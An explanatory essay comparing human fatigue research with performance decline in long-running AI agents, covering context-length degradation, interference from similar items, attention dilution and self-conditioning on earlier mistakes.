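# Degraded operating states in long-running AI agents, and the comparison with fatigue

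## What is fatigue, and what would count as its counterpart in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools and seeing their results. An agent asked to debug a large program, for example, might read files, edit code, run tests and try again for hours or days, with nobody checking each step. Agents can get worse during such a run. Old material, including earlier mistakes, builds up in the text the model works from, and the agent's effort or even its goal can shift. An agent is in a degraded state when it does worse at a step than a fresh copy would at the same step.

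Some researchers call this "cognitive fatigue", a term that suggests remedies like those used for tired workers. Employers and regulators watch workers for signs of fatigue, send them to rest and cap their hours. The equivalents for agents are monitors (such as a running score called the Fatigue Index), fresh starts in place of rest, and limits modelled on working-time rules. These remedies have a decent chance of working if the agent's decline resembles fatigue in the ways that matter. If the resemblance is only superficial, they may treat the wrong problem. So it helps to be fairly exact about what fatigue is in people and where in an agent something similar could occur.

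### Fatigue in people

*Cabin Crew Fatigue Management*, a page from ICAO, the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, defines fatigue as a physiological state in which a person has less capacity for mental or physical work. It lists the causes as lost sleep or long wakefulness, the phase of the body clock, and workload. Because this definition describes a state of the body, how tired a person feels may not match how fatigued they are.

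The definition also covers two conditions that a scientist would want to separate. The review *Fatigue in Aviation* (2021) distinguishes sleepiness, which comes mainly from lost sleep, time awake and a disturbed body clock, from mental fatigue, which comes mainly from time on a task and its mental load. In practice, the two add to each other. For example, a pilot at the end of a night flight has usually been awake and at the controls too long.

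Sleepiness itself has two sources. Van Dongen and Dinges (2005), in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*, describe them as two pressures. Pressure for sleep builds up with every waking hour and drains away during sleep. The body clock supplies an opposing pressure for wakefulness, strongest in the early evening and weakest in the early morning. To a first approximation, impairment follows the difference:

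net pressure for sleep = pressure from time awake − pressure for wakefulness from the body clock

Performance therefore does not fall steadily as time awake increases. Someone who has been awake for 48 hours often does better in the morning than a few hours earlier, in the middle of the night, because the body clock raises alertness during the day.

### Measuring it

The standard instrument is the psychomotor vigilance test, which is deliberately dull. Lim and Dinges (2008) describe the usual version in *Sleep Deprivation and Vigilant Attention*. A person watches a small rectangle on a dark screen for ten minutes. At random intervals of two to ten seconds, a millisecond counter appears in the rectangle, and the person presses a button as fast as possible to stop it. The counter then shows the reaction time for one second. A response slower than 500 milliseconds counts as a lapse, and a press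 with no counter on the screen counts as a false start.

The test is reliable. When the same people retake it, the correlation for the number of lapses is 0.888. People also barely improve with practice, so researchers can repeat the test every two hours for days without scores drifting upwards.

It also lets researchers separate the sources of fatigue. An increase in lapses within a single sitting suggests an effect of time on task. Van Dongen and Dinges note that a 20-minute sitting produces far more than twice the lapses of a 10-minute one. Differences between day and night sittings suggest an effect of the body clock, and a rise from one day to the next suggests an effect of lost sleep. These sources interact, since lost sleep makes performance decline faster within a sitting. Lim and Dinges report that the performance of sleep-deprived people declines measurably within the first several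 minutes.

### Two weeks of short nights

In 2003, Van Dongen, Dinges and two colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published the experiment most relevant to the comparison with agents. They tested whether people can get used to sleeping less. Earlier researchers had often concluded that people can, and that sleeping four to six hours a night does little harm.

*Behavioral and Physiological Consequences of Sleep Restriction* (Banks and Dinges, 2007) describes the experiment. Healthy adults lived in a laboratory for 20 days. The researchers randomly assigned 13 of them to four hours in bed, 13 to six hours and 9 to eight hours, for 14 consecutive nights. Participants took the vigilance test nine times a day. A separate group went without sleep for 88 hours, so the researchers could compare the impairment from restricted sleep with that from total sleep loss.

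Lapses rose steadily in the four-hour and six-hour groups (p < 0.001 for each) and did not rise significantly in the eight-hour group (p = 0.29). By day 7 the six-hour group averaged 54 lapses a day and the four-hour group 70. On average, both groups kept getting worse rather than adapting, and they reached levels otherwise seen only after one or more nights without sleep. A statistical model fitted the lapses well using only one quantity, the total time a person had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day.

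Participants' own sleepiness ratings jumped when the short nights began and then hardly moved, while their lapses kept increasing almost linearly. At the end of the 14 days, when performance was at its worst, people in both restricted groups described themselves as only slightly sleepy. People fail to notice impairment when it builds up slowly, as it did here. This happens less, or not at all, with total sleep loss, because people who stay up all night feel the effects at once.

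The groups were small, so a second experiment from the same year is useful. Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues (2003), in *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery*, gave 66 volunteers three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week. Lapses rose steadily at three hours and at five. At seven hours people reacted more slowly but did not lapse more often, and at nine hours their performance held steady. This dose-response pattern is among the best-supported findings in the field.

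Averages hide large differences in how people respond to sleep loss. Van Dongen and Dinges describe a study in which 19 adults stayed awake for 36 hours on two occasions, weeks apart. Some were barely impaired and others were severely impaired, and each person showed the same pattern the second time. Stable differences between individuals accounted for 67.5% of the variance in the vigilance data.

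### A spent resource or a change of priorities?

Sleepiness clearly has a bodily cause, even if the chemistry is unsettled. There is less agreement about what causes mental fatigue, which comes from hours of hard thinking. *The effects of intrinsic motivation on mental fatigue* (2021) sets out the two standard explanations, which are that the worker either runs short of some finite resource or loses the desire to continue.

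The best recent evidence for a bodily cause comes from *A neuro-metabolic account* (Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues, 2022). In the study, 40 people did memory and task-switching exercises for six and a quarter hours. 24 of them did a hard version, in which, for example, they had to say whether a letter matched the one three places back. The other 16 did an easy version, in which they compared it with the letter just before. Between exercises, everyone chose between a small reward that came soon or took little effort and a 50-euro reward that required waiting or more effort.

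By the end of the day, the hard group had more glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal, in a part of the prefrontal cortex that handles deliberate control. The visual cortex showed no such rise. The hard group also increasingly chose options that involved less waiting or less effort, including physical effort. Wiehler and colleagues infer that the glutamate build-up makes that part of the prefrontal cortex harder to use.

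The experiment found a change in what people were willing to do, which makes it hard to read as proof of lost capacity. The hard group's accuracy did not fall any faster than the easy group's, and both stayed above 80% all day. Self-rated fatigue rose about equally in both groups. Wiehler and colleagues also reject the older theory that self-control burns up blood glucose.

*Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* (2018) traces the motivational view of fatigue to the psychologist Edward Thorndike and describes Robert Hockey's modern version. In that version, tired people keep up their performance through extra effort if the goal matters enough, although this is uncomfortable. Otherwise, they lower the goal or drop it. The main evidence for this view is that rewards improve tired people's performance. Lim and Dinges cite an experiment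 in which incentives reversed the decline over time on a task, so the participants presumably still had the capacity to do it well.

Wiehler and colleagues reply that the brain could switch to something better without producing a feeling of exhaustion. They add that people with burnout or depression are too tired to enjoy the alternatives that fatigue is supposed to free them to pursue.

Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, raise another problem for a popular motivational account, which defines the cost of effort as the value of whatever else the mind could be doing. If the alternative is daydreaming, its value is the same whether the current task is to remember the letter shown two back or three back, so both tasks should feel equally costly, but they don't. A defender can reply that the harder task leaves less room for daydreaming on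 the side. That reply works, but it makes the account depend on how the alternative is defined, and Otto and colleagues think the definition is too loose. They find no consensus on where the cost of mental effort comes from.

The dispute is still open, but one practical difference between the accounts applies to agents whichever is right. If fatigue is a bodily build-up, it needs time to clear, whereas if it is a change of priorities, it can reverse as soon as the stakes change.

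### What can change inside an agent

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of a word. At its core is a very large set of numbers, the weights, which the developer sets during training. To produce a token, the model takes all the text it can currently see, its context, runs a fixed calculation on that text using the weights, and gets a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the context and runs the calculation again. In symbols, with W for the weights and c for the context:

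probability of the next token = f(W, c)

The model alone can only produce text. The harness, ordinary software around the model, turns it into an agent. When the model writes a request to run a test or open a file, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the context, which the model reads before writing its next request. One continuous run of this loop is a session. Over a long session, the context grows from a few instructions to a very long transcript of requests, results, errors and plans. The context window is the maximum size the context can reach, so the harness has to shorten the transcript or start afresh before the session hits that limit.

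An ordinary agent's weights are the same at step 500 of a session as at step 5, because nothing updates them during use. The context is different, and so are the files, programs and websites that the agent has been working on.

Random token selection and stored intermediate results carry little from one step to the next beyond what is already in the weights and the context. Each token is chosen partly by chance, but the random choices at step 5 affect step 500 only through the tokens they put into the context. Servers also store intermediate results from earlier tokens to save time. Those results follow from the weights and the context, so a server could discard and recompute them with no loss apart from rounding.

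So any degraded state must lie in the context or the environment, unless a company switches models partway through a session or builds an agent that retrains itself as it works. An engineer could look up whether either had happened. In a sleep-deprived person, by contrast, the tissue that does the thinking has itself changed.

The split between context and environment matters in practice because a reset, which ends the session and starts a new one, clears only the context. Suppose an agent has forty failed repair attempts in its context and has left the project full of half-finished files. A reset removes the attempts, but the files are still there when the new session starts. Notes that an agent saves for the next session are part of the environment until that session reads them, and then they become part of its context.

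Unlike sleep researchers, experimenters working with an AI agent can therefore save a degraded state exactly, run it a hundred times, then delete one paragraph from the context and run it a hundred more times.

### Four tests

Research on human fatigue suggests four tests for whether AI agents can be fatigued in more than a figurative sense.

**Does performance fall while the difficulty of the task stays the same?** *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery* (2026) defines cognitive fatigability as a decline over time in measured performance under a defined demand. The vigilance test meets this condition because the task is the same in minute nine as in minute one. The difficulty of agents' work rarely stays constant. The last steps of a software project are often the hardest, so an agent that fails late may be failing because the work got harder.

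Practice can also hide a decline. People in the Pennsylvania experiment did sums as well, and the eight-hour group got steadily better at them over the two weeks, while the four-hour group hardly improved but never got worse than it had been at the start. Van Dongen and Dinges point out that without the eight-hour group for comparison, one would have concluded that short nights did no harm. An agent likewise picks up useful knowledge of a project as it works, which can hide a decline in its performance. The right control is a fresh copy of the agent that has the facts it needs for the step but none of the history.

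**Does the decline in performance spread to unrelated abilities?** Lost sleep slows reactions and also harms working memory and executive attention, according to *Neurocognitive consequences of sleep deprivation*. But the people who do worst on the vigilance test are not always those who do worst on memory tasks, and performance tends to drop more on dull tasks than on absorbing ones.

I think performance on an unrelated task is the test that separates fatigue from misinformation. A clerk who starts using an out-of-date price list at noon will make more errors from then on, though the work is no harder, and the errors will stop when somebody brings the right list. Nobody would call the clerk tired, because the clerk's arithmetic was fine all along. The equivalent check for an agent is to insert an unrelated question, perhaps a chemistry problem, into the middle of a long coding session and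 compare the answer with a fresh copy's.

**Does a pause or a reset restore performance?** Rest restores performance in people, though not always quickly. After 88 hours awake, two nights with seven hours in bed brought vigilance almost back to normal. But after two weeks of short nights, performance only partly recovered with two nights of eight hours. Naps also help, but people perform badly for a while after waking.

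If the harness stops an agent overnight and restarts it in the morning, the agent resumes with the same weights and context, though the outside world may have changed. Time off therefore cannot help the agent itself, but a reset can because it replaces the context. How much a reset helps has to be measured, and the measurement must include what the agent loses with the old context.

**Can the worker tell that it is impaired?** People can at first, then less and less, as the sleepiness ratings showed. An outside observer may do better by watching performance, even when the person gives no warning. Lim and Dinges report that reaction times rise linearly in the five minutes before a sleep-deprived person stops responding for 30 seconds.

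Researchers can ask an agent before each step how likely it is to succeed, then compare the answers with the results. If its confidence stayed level while its success rate fell, that would closely match the human pattern. A single alarming or reassuring remark from an agent about its own condition would be weak evidence, because the agent produces the remark from the same context that may be causing the trouble.

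## Does a model get worse as its context fills up?

An agent's context grows throughout a session, so if length alone made models worse, every long session would move towards a degraded state, whatever the agent was doing. Researchers can test this fairly directly by giving a model the same question twice, once with only the text it needs and once with a lot of other text around it, and comparing the scores.

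### Context Rot

*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, July 2025) reports the best-known experiments of this kind. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and two sizes of Qwen3. All three researchers work at Chroma, which makes a database for finding the right text to put in a prompt, so their company gains if long prompts work badly. But they published their code, so others can check the results.

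Hong and colleagues' main test hides one sentence, the "needle", in a long text and asks a question that only the needle answers. The usual version is easy because the question and the needle share most of their words. For each of two questions, they wrote eight needles, some close to the question's wording and some much vaguer. They placed the needles at 11 positions in essays or research papers of eight different lengths. In short texts, the better models found even the vague needles. Scores fell as the text got longer, and they fell faster for the vague needles. The same question and needle had worked in a short text, so the added text must have caused the drop.

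Added text does more harm when it nearly answers the question. Hong and colleagues tested this by adding such sentences, which they call distractors. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. The right answer was to write every week, and one distractor gave a college professor's advice to write every day. One distractor lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

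Strangely, all 18 models did better, on average, when the sentences around the needle were shuffled than when they formed coherent essays. Hong and colleagues offer no firm explanation. But the shuffled text was just as long, so the number of tokens can't be the only thing that affects performance.

Another test, closer to ordinary use, had 306 questions about a user's past chats. The full chat histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, and the parts needed for an answer averaged about 300. Every model did clearly better when given only those parts. Much of the gap in the Claude models came from declining to answer. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history gave no dates for a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it gave both.

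In the last test, models had to copy a run of one repeated word with a single different word somewhere in it. The runs ranged from 25 to 10,000 words, and every model did worse as the runs got longer. The score adjusts for length, so a constant error rate would have left it roughly flat. But copying a run requires keeping count of the identical words, which is harder with 10,000 words than with 25, so I would not treat the test's difficulty as constant.

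At around 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B sometimes stopped copying and wrote things like "I'm not in the mood. I need to chill out." It then kept repeating the same few sentences, so it had probably switched from one repetitive text to another, even though the words sound like a tired worker's. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in a similar way at 10,000 words, but it produced part of a web address about a sheriff in Orange County, which doesn't sound like tiredness.

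*Context Rot* reports most of its scores only in charts, but *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) gives figures for 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. At the longer length, the median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy, Llama 3.1 405B lost 26.5, and one model lost none. Most models also invented more answers about things the documents never mentioned.

### Length with nothing to distract

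A model could do worse on a long text simply because it fails to find the part it needs. Du, Tian and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). They took short problems in arithmetic, school maths, general knowledge and programming, split each into the facts and the question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the two. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word.

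Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, about as many as at the original length. But its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Mistral 7B, another small open model, showed the same pattern.

Du and colleagues then made the filler as harmless as they could. Replacing the essays with blank spaces helped, but Llama still lost 48 points on a task that only required adding up three numbers from a list. Next they masked the filler, which means that the model could not draw on those tokens at all. The only remaining difference from the short version was that the facts and the question were further apart. Scores still fell:

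| Task, with 30,000 masked tokens | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0% → 47.0% | 66.0% → 32.0% |
| School maths | 86.1% → 66.5% | 64.5% → 49.4% |
| General knowledge | 62.8% → 41.7% | 53.8% → 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 26.9% |

Three larger commercial models held up much better when Du and colleagues tested them with blank spaces. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums, 1 point on general knowledge, 3.1 on programming and 7 on school maths. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school maths. The results for Claude look unreliable because two rows of its scores are identical to the decimal, which suggests a copying error. Its general knowledge score also fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. I suspect Claude was not giving its answers in the expected form.

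I also have a reservation about the phrase "perfect retrieval", because a model that can recite the facts when asked may not pick them out when solving the problem. Du and colleagues' proposed remedy fits either reading. They had the model copy out the relevant facts, then gave it only those facts and the question in a fresh prompt. When the original prompt included 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's score on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%.

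### Interference from similar items

An agent that has run the same test forty times has forty similar reports in its context, and only the latest describes the current program. Blank space is therefore a poor model of what fills an agent's context. Wang and Sun (2025) studied a simple form of this situation in *Unable to Forget*, using a design from psychologists' research on proactive interference, in which older associations get in the way of newer ones.

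In Wang and Sun's test, a model reads a stream of updates, such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: hammer", that repeatedly change the value of each of 46 categories. It then has to give the latest value for each category. The instructions make this clear, and the model doesn't have to work anything out. Wang and Sun varied the number of updates per category from 3 to 400 and tested models from Qwen3-0.6B up to DeepSeek-V3, along with versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

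Accuracy fell in every model roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 10 updates to 20 lowered it about as much as going from 100 to 200. Most mid-sized models started with perfect accuracy and fell to zero or close to it by 400 updates, while the largest stayed fairly accurate. Most wrong answers were older values of the same category. Under heavy interference, models also began to give values that had never appeared.

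Adding updates also lengthens the text, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the stream the same and changed only the number of categories in the question. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly 100% accurate when asked to report two categories and under 5% accurate when asked to report all 46. Accuracy can therefore collapse even when the text gets no longer. But reporting 46 values is also more work than reporting two, so the experiment does not isolate interference as cleanly as they suggest.

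Wang and Sun's attempts to fix the problem are better evidence. Telling the model to forget all earlier values of a category improved accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and the errors then clustered around the place where the instruction appeared. They got much better results by inserting a fake exchange, which consisted of a question about the current values, a made-up reply, and a new request that presented the remaining updates as a fresh task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well at 150 updates as it had at 30 to 45 without the exchange. The old values were all still in the context, which was now slightly longer, but they looked like part of a finished task.

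In experiments that Wang and Sun cite, people's recall gets worse with the first few outdated items and then levels off, whereas the models' recall declined steadily. People's recall apparently levels off because they forget old associations as they learn new ones. People can also forget on request to some extent, which these models mostly could not do.

### Why would length hurt?

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and they have tested some much better than others. The one that gets mentioned most is attention dilution.

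A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, every token gathers information from earlier tokens through a step called attention. The model gives each of those tokens a relevance score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a token = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all visible tokens

Because the total is fixed, every extra token takes a little weight from the others. Suppose that one relevant token scores 8 and every irrelevant token scores 0. Since e^8 is about 2,981 and e^0 is 1, the relevant token gets 2,981 ÷ (2,981 + 1,000) of the weight when there are 1,000 irrelevant ones, or about 75%. With more irrelevant tokens its share shrinks quickly:

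| Irrelevant tokens | Weight on the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 2.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

The arithmetic is certain, but it is conjecture whether dilution explains much of the measured decline. A model can make up for dilution by scoring relevant tokens somewhat higher. Among 100,000 irrelevant tokens, raising a relevant token's score from 8 to 12.6 brings its share of attention back to 75%. Real models also run many attention steps side by side in each layer, and some of these steps may be far more selective than others. The masking experiment shows that dilution can't be the whole cause, at least in two small models, because masked tokens get no weight.

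The same formula suggests why distractors are so harmful. In the case with 1,000 irrelevant tokens, one added distractor that scores 7 takes as much weight as about 1,100 irrelevant tokens, and the right token's share drops from 75% to 59%. With four such distractors, the share is 36%, and together they outweigh the right token. Raising the score of everything that looks relevant doesn't help, because it raises the distractors too, so the model has to distinguish them from the right token. Chroma's tests and Wang and Sun's experiments show that distractors do harm, but neither measured attention weights, so it is an inference that the harm comes through attention.

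A different proposal is that models use some parts of their context better than others. The classic evidence is *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short passages, one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 1.3, MPT-30B-Instruct and LongChat-13B. Accuracy generally followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. Moving the passage could lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by more than 20 points, at worst to below the 56.1% it scored with no passages.

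Liu and colleagues demonstrated the effect for the models of 2023, but later tests found different patterns. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-context tests running to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best with the most recent text, and often better with the middle than with the beginning. Hong and colleagues found no notable difference between the 11 needle positions they tested. I wouldn't rely on a rule like "never put anything important in the middle" for a current model without testing it on that model.

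Training could explain these shifting patterns, and the last of the usual explanations is that models get little training on long texts. Liu and colleagues note that the memory and computing that attention needs grow with the square of the text's length, so developers have trained mostly on short texts. MPT-30B, for instance, trained on a trillion tokens in sequences of 2,048, then on only 50 billion in sequences of 8,192. A model trained this way has had little training in linking tokens that are far apart.

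Liu and colleagues have some indirect evidence for the training explanation. The position of the answer hardly affected the performance of encoder-decoder models, which have a different design, on texts no longer than those in their training. On longer texts, the U-shape appeared. Du and colleagues also favour training as an explanation for the drop with masked filler, where only distance had changed. Neither team ran the direct test, which would be to train two otherwise identical models, one of them on many more long texts.

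Distance can't be the full explanation either. Du and colleagues also put the blank spaces before the facts, so that the facts and the question stayed next to each other. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. They conclude that length itself does the damage. I think at least two things are probably going wrong, because scores fell both in the masked version, where dilution could not operate, and in this one, where the distance between the facts and the question did not change.

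### When more context helps

A model also gets most of what it needs for a particular job from the text in its context. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of questions correctly with no passages and 88.3% when given only the passage containing the answer. Adding more passages can help even when most of them are useless, because the right one is more likely to be among them. When a search engine chose the passages, however, going from 20 to 50 raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by only about 1.5 points.

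In-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from worked examples in its prompt, is the clearest case where a longer context helps. If a company wants to sort customers' messages into 80 categories of its own, ten examples leave most categories without an example, while a thousand can cover every category several times.

Dilution should matter much less here. In the worked example above, the single relevant token's share shrank because only the number of irrelevant tokens grew. If the number of relevant tokens grows at the same rate, their combined share does not change.

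Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report results in *ATLAS* that fit this. They tested 26 models on eight kinds of task, most of them at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. Each score is a weighted average over a range of lengths, with longer ones counting more. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.3 out of 100 on in-context learning across the full range of lengths. Its retrieval score was 85.0 for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and 49.7 for lengths up to a million.

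GPT-5.2 showed the same split, scoring 98.0 on in-context learning while its retrieval score fell from 88.2 to 47.3. The fall is partly an artefact of the ATLAS software, which cuts out the middle of a text that is too long for a model's context window. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of published scores, lists GPT-5.2's window as 256,000 tokens, so in the longest tests the model may never have received the passage it was supposed to find. Its in-context learning score presumably stayed high because the examples left after the cut taught the same task.

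Scores this close to 100 can't show that extra examples helped, but they do rule out the idea that a long context makes a model worse at every task.

### How much of the effect is left?

All the models in *Context Rot* are now well over a year old, and the effect on retrieval has shrunk fast. One of the hardest common tests is OpenAI's eight-needle MRCR, in which a long conversation contains eight similar requests and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, say the third. The other seven act as distractors. At lengths between 512,000 and a million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% in March 2026, according to *Long Context Benchmarks*. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model from September 2026, reports 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra at the same lengths. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, Astra scored 100%.

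This counts against Wang and Sun's suggestion in *Unable to Forget* that weak resistance to interference is inherent in transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. It would be surprising for an inherent weakness to shrink this much in six months. But eight similar requests are far fewer than 400 outdated values, and Astra might still fail at 400.

Other recent scores, from a test called GraphWalks, are harder to interpret because the task itself gets harder as the prompt gets longer. The test asks a model to trace links through a network described in the prompt, and a longer prompt means a bigger network. Agentpedia, a website that reports on model releases, gives figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5. When the model had to follow links outwards from a starting point, its score fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million. When it only had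 to find which points link to a given one, it scored 97.5 at a million tokens.

Retrieval is also the ability that developers measure most and, I suspect, train for most. MRCR is the only long-context test that OpenAI's launch page reports for Astra. Finding a passage is different from reasoning well when the context holds 500,000 unrelated tokens. Du and colleagues tested reasoning with unrelated tokens, but on much weaker models and much shorter texts. Their experiment would be cheap to repeat on the models of late 2026. Until somebody does, I would guess that a small loss in reasoning remains, since GPT-4o's losses were already small at 30,000 tokens, though agents now work with far longer contexts.

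### Does this count as fatigue?

Models do worse as the context grows even when the task gets no harder. In Chroma's needle test and in the experiments of Du and colleagues, the problem stayed the same and only the surrounding text grew. Many other long-context results don't hold difficulty constant. *CL-bench* (2026), for example, tests whether models can learn new material from their prompt, and reports that every model did worse as the material got longer. But there was also more to learn, so a person would probably have done worse too.

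The evidence is mixed on whether the decline spreads to unrelated abilities. Du and colleagues came close to running the check proposed earlier, which was to insert an unrelated question into a long session. Their filler had nothing to do with the problems, yet the two small models got worse at arithmetic, school maths, general knowledge and programming. This looks more like a general impairment than like a clerk using the wrong price list. The decline is less uniform in larger models. Huang and colleagues found that retrieval and question answering declined most with length, code understanding declined less, and in-context learning barely declined in some models. Fatigue also affects people's abilities unevenly, but I don't know of any demanding mental task that people do equally well after two nights without sleep.

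A more basic problem with the comparison to fatigue is that the models in these experiments had not been working. The researchers pasted in a long text, and the model was worse from the first token of its answer, whereas fatigue builds up through work. An agent's context grows as it works, so length and working time normally rise together. But the effect of length should appear at once in an agent that reads a huge file in its first minute, and should not appear at all in an agent that works for ten hours with a short context.

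In practice, an agent's context is full of superseded files, old test results and abandoned plans, which resemble the current ones and can act as distractors. *FronTalk* (2026) comes closer to these conditions than tests that fill the context with blank space or unrelated essays. In its conversations, a model builds a web page and revises it turn by turn. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did well in early turns and much worse in later ones, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the length fairly well. In a follow-up on 12 of the conversations, limiting the context improved Claude's results, even when the limit was as strict as 10,000 tokens. But under every limit tried, Claude did significantly worse than when it got the whole job in a single request, so the length of the context explains only part of the decline.

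## Do an agent's own mistakes lead to more mistakes?

By step 200 of a session, much of what an agent reads is its own earlier output, some of it wrong. Those mistakes may make further mistakes more likely, an effect researchers call self-conditioning. If so, an agent could get worse even when the length of the context doesn't affect its performance. To detect self-conditioning, researchers first need to know how often an agent would fail if its mistakes had no influence on later steps.

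### How small error rates add up

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability p, that one step's result doesn't affect the next, and that a single mistake ruins the job. The chance of finishing t steps is then p multiplied by itself t times:

chance of success = p^t

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to find the length of job that an agent completes half the time, which is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p).

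| Success rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | about 690 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | about 6,900 steps |

The agent in the top row completes a 100-step job about one time in three and a 1,000-step job about one time in 23,000. But it is never in a degraded state, because it is as likely to get step 1,000 right as step 1. A high failure rate on long jobs is therefore not evidence of anything like fatigue.

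Self-conditioning can't change these figures, because the first mistake already fails the job. It matters in work that can continue after a mistake, as most real work can. Suppose an agent starts with a 1% error rate per step, and each mistake in its context adds another percentage point. Over 200 steps it would make about 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 2 if the rate had stayed at 1%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a feedback loop would be worth finding.

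### Planting mistakes in the history

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's mistakes lead to more mistakes, using a task that needs almost no skill. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model doesn't have to plan or recall any facts.

All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Compounding alone could explain this, since a constant success rate of 95% per turn would be low enough to produce it. Sinha and colleagues therefore also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong. With a constant error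 rate, accuracy on this measure would have stayed the same from turn to turn, but it fell.

They then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, any drop since the first turn had to come from something other than mistakes, presumably the longer context. This drop was smaller in larger models, and the largest, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, had nearly perfect accuracy. But planted mistakes lowered accuracy in all the models that answered without reasoning first, whatever their size, and more mistakes lowered it further.

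This is good evidence for self-conditioning, because the turn number, the length and the job were the same in every version. The effect appeared even though the researchers had planted the mistakes and the models hadn't made them, so it comes from the text in the context and not from having worked for 100 turns.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning results from how models are trained. A language model learns to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after a long run of wrong answers, that is another wrong answer. If this is right, self-conditioning is in-context learning from bad examples, and it isn't surprising that larger models show it too.

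### Does reasoning remove the effect?

Reasoning models, which are trained to write out their working before they answer, behaved differently. At turn 100, the Qwen3 reasoning models were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Developers train these models by rewarding correct results, which may weaken their tendency to continue patterns in the context. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn mostly afresh. When the researchers read the reasoning, they found that the models never referred back to their earlier answers.

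Writing out the working doesn't seem to be enough on its own to stop mistakes from leading to more mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues prompted ordinary models to reason step by step, the models still got worse as the planted error rate rose. Telling models to check their previous total before each turn helped the Gemma3 models early on, but the checks filled up the context and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.

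A simpler fix, a sliding window that keeps only the most recent turns in the context, worked better. Gemma3 12B kept going for longer with a window, and smaller windows helped more. But a window removes mistakes and also shortens the context, so either change could account for some of the gain. A window also suits this task unusually well, because the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns. An agent doing repairs, by contrast, might well retry one it had rejected if the reason was no longer in its context.

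Most leading models now reason before they answer, so self-conditioning in this narrow form may have largely disappeared. But running sums are very unlike agents' work. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three agent tests that another team had annotated. They estimate that mistakes caused by earlier mistakes contributed to roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). These are rough judgements about runs with no control group. An agent that pages through useless search results for an hour may be copying its earlier mistakes, or it may have no better approach.

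*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes one such loop in agents built on small models. They tended to repeat a tool request that they had just seen fail, because its exact text was in the context. Explicitly telling them not to repeat it didn't help. Error messages that quoted the failed request, as many do, roughly doubled the odds of another attempt. Replacing the request's text with a description of what had gone wrong gave the agent the same diagnosis, but cut the probability of repeating the request by a factor of about 500,000.

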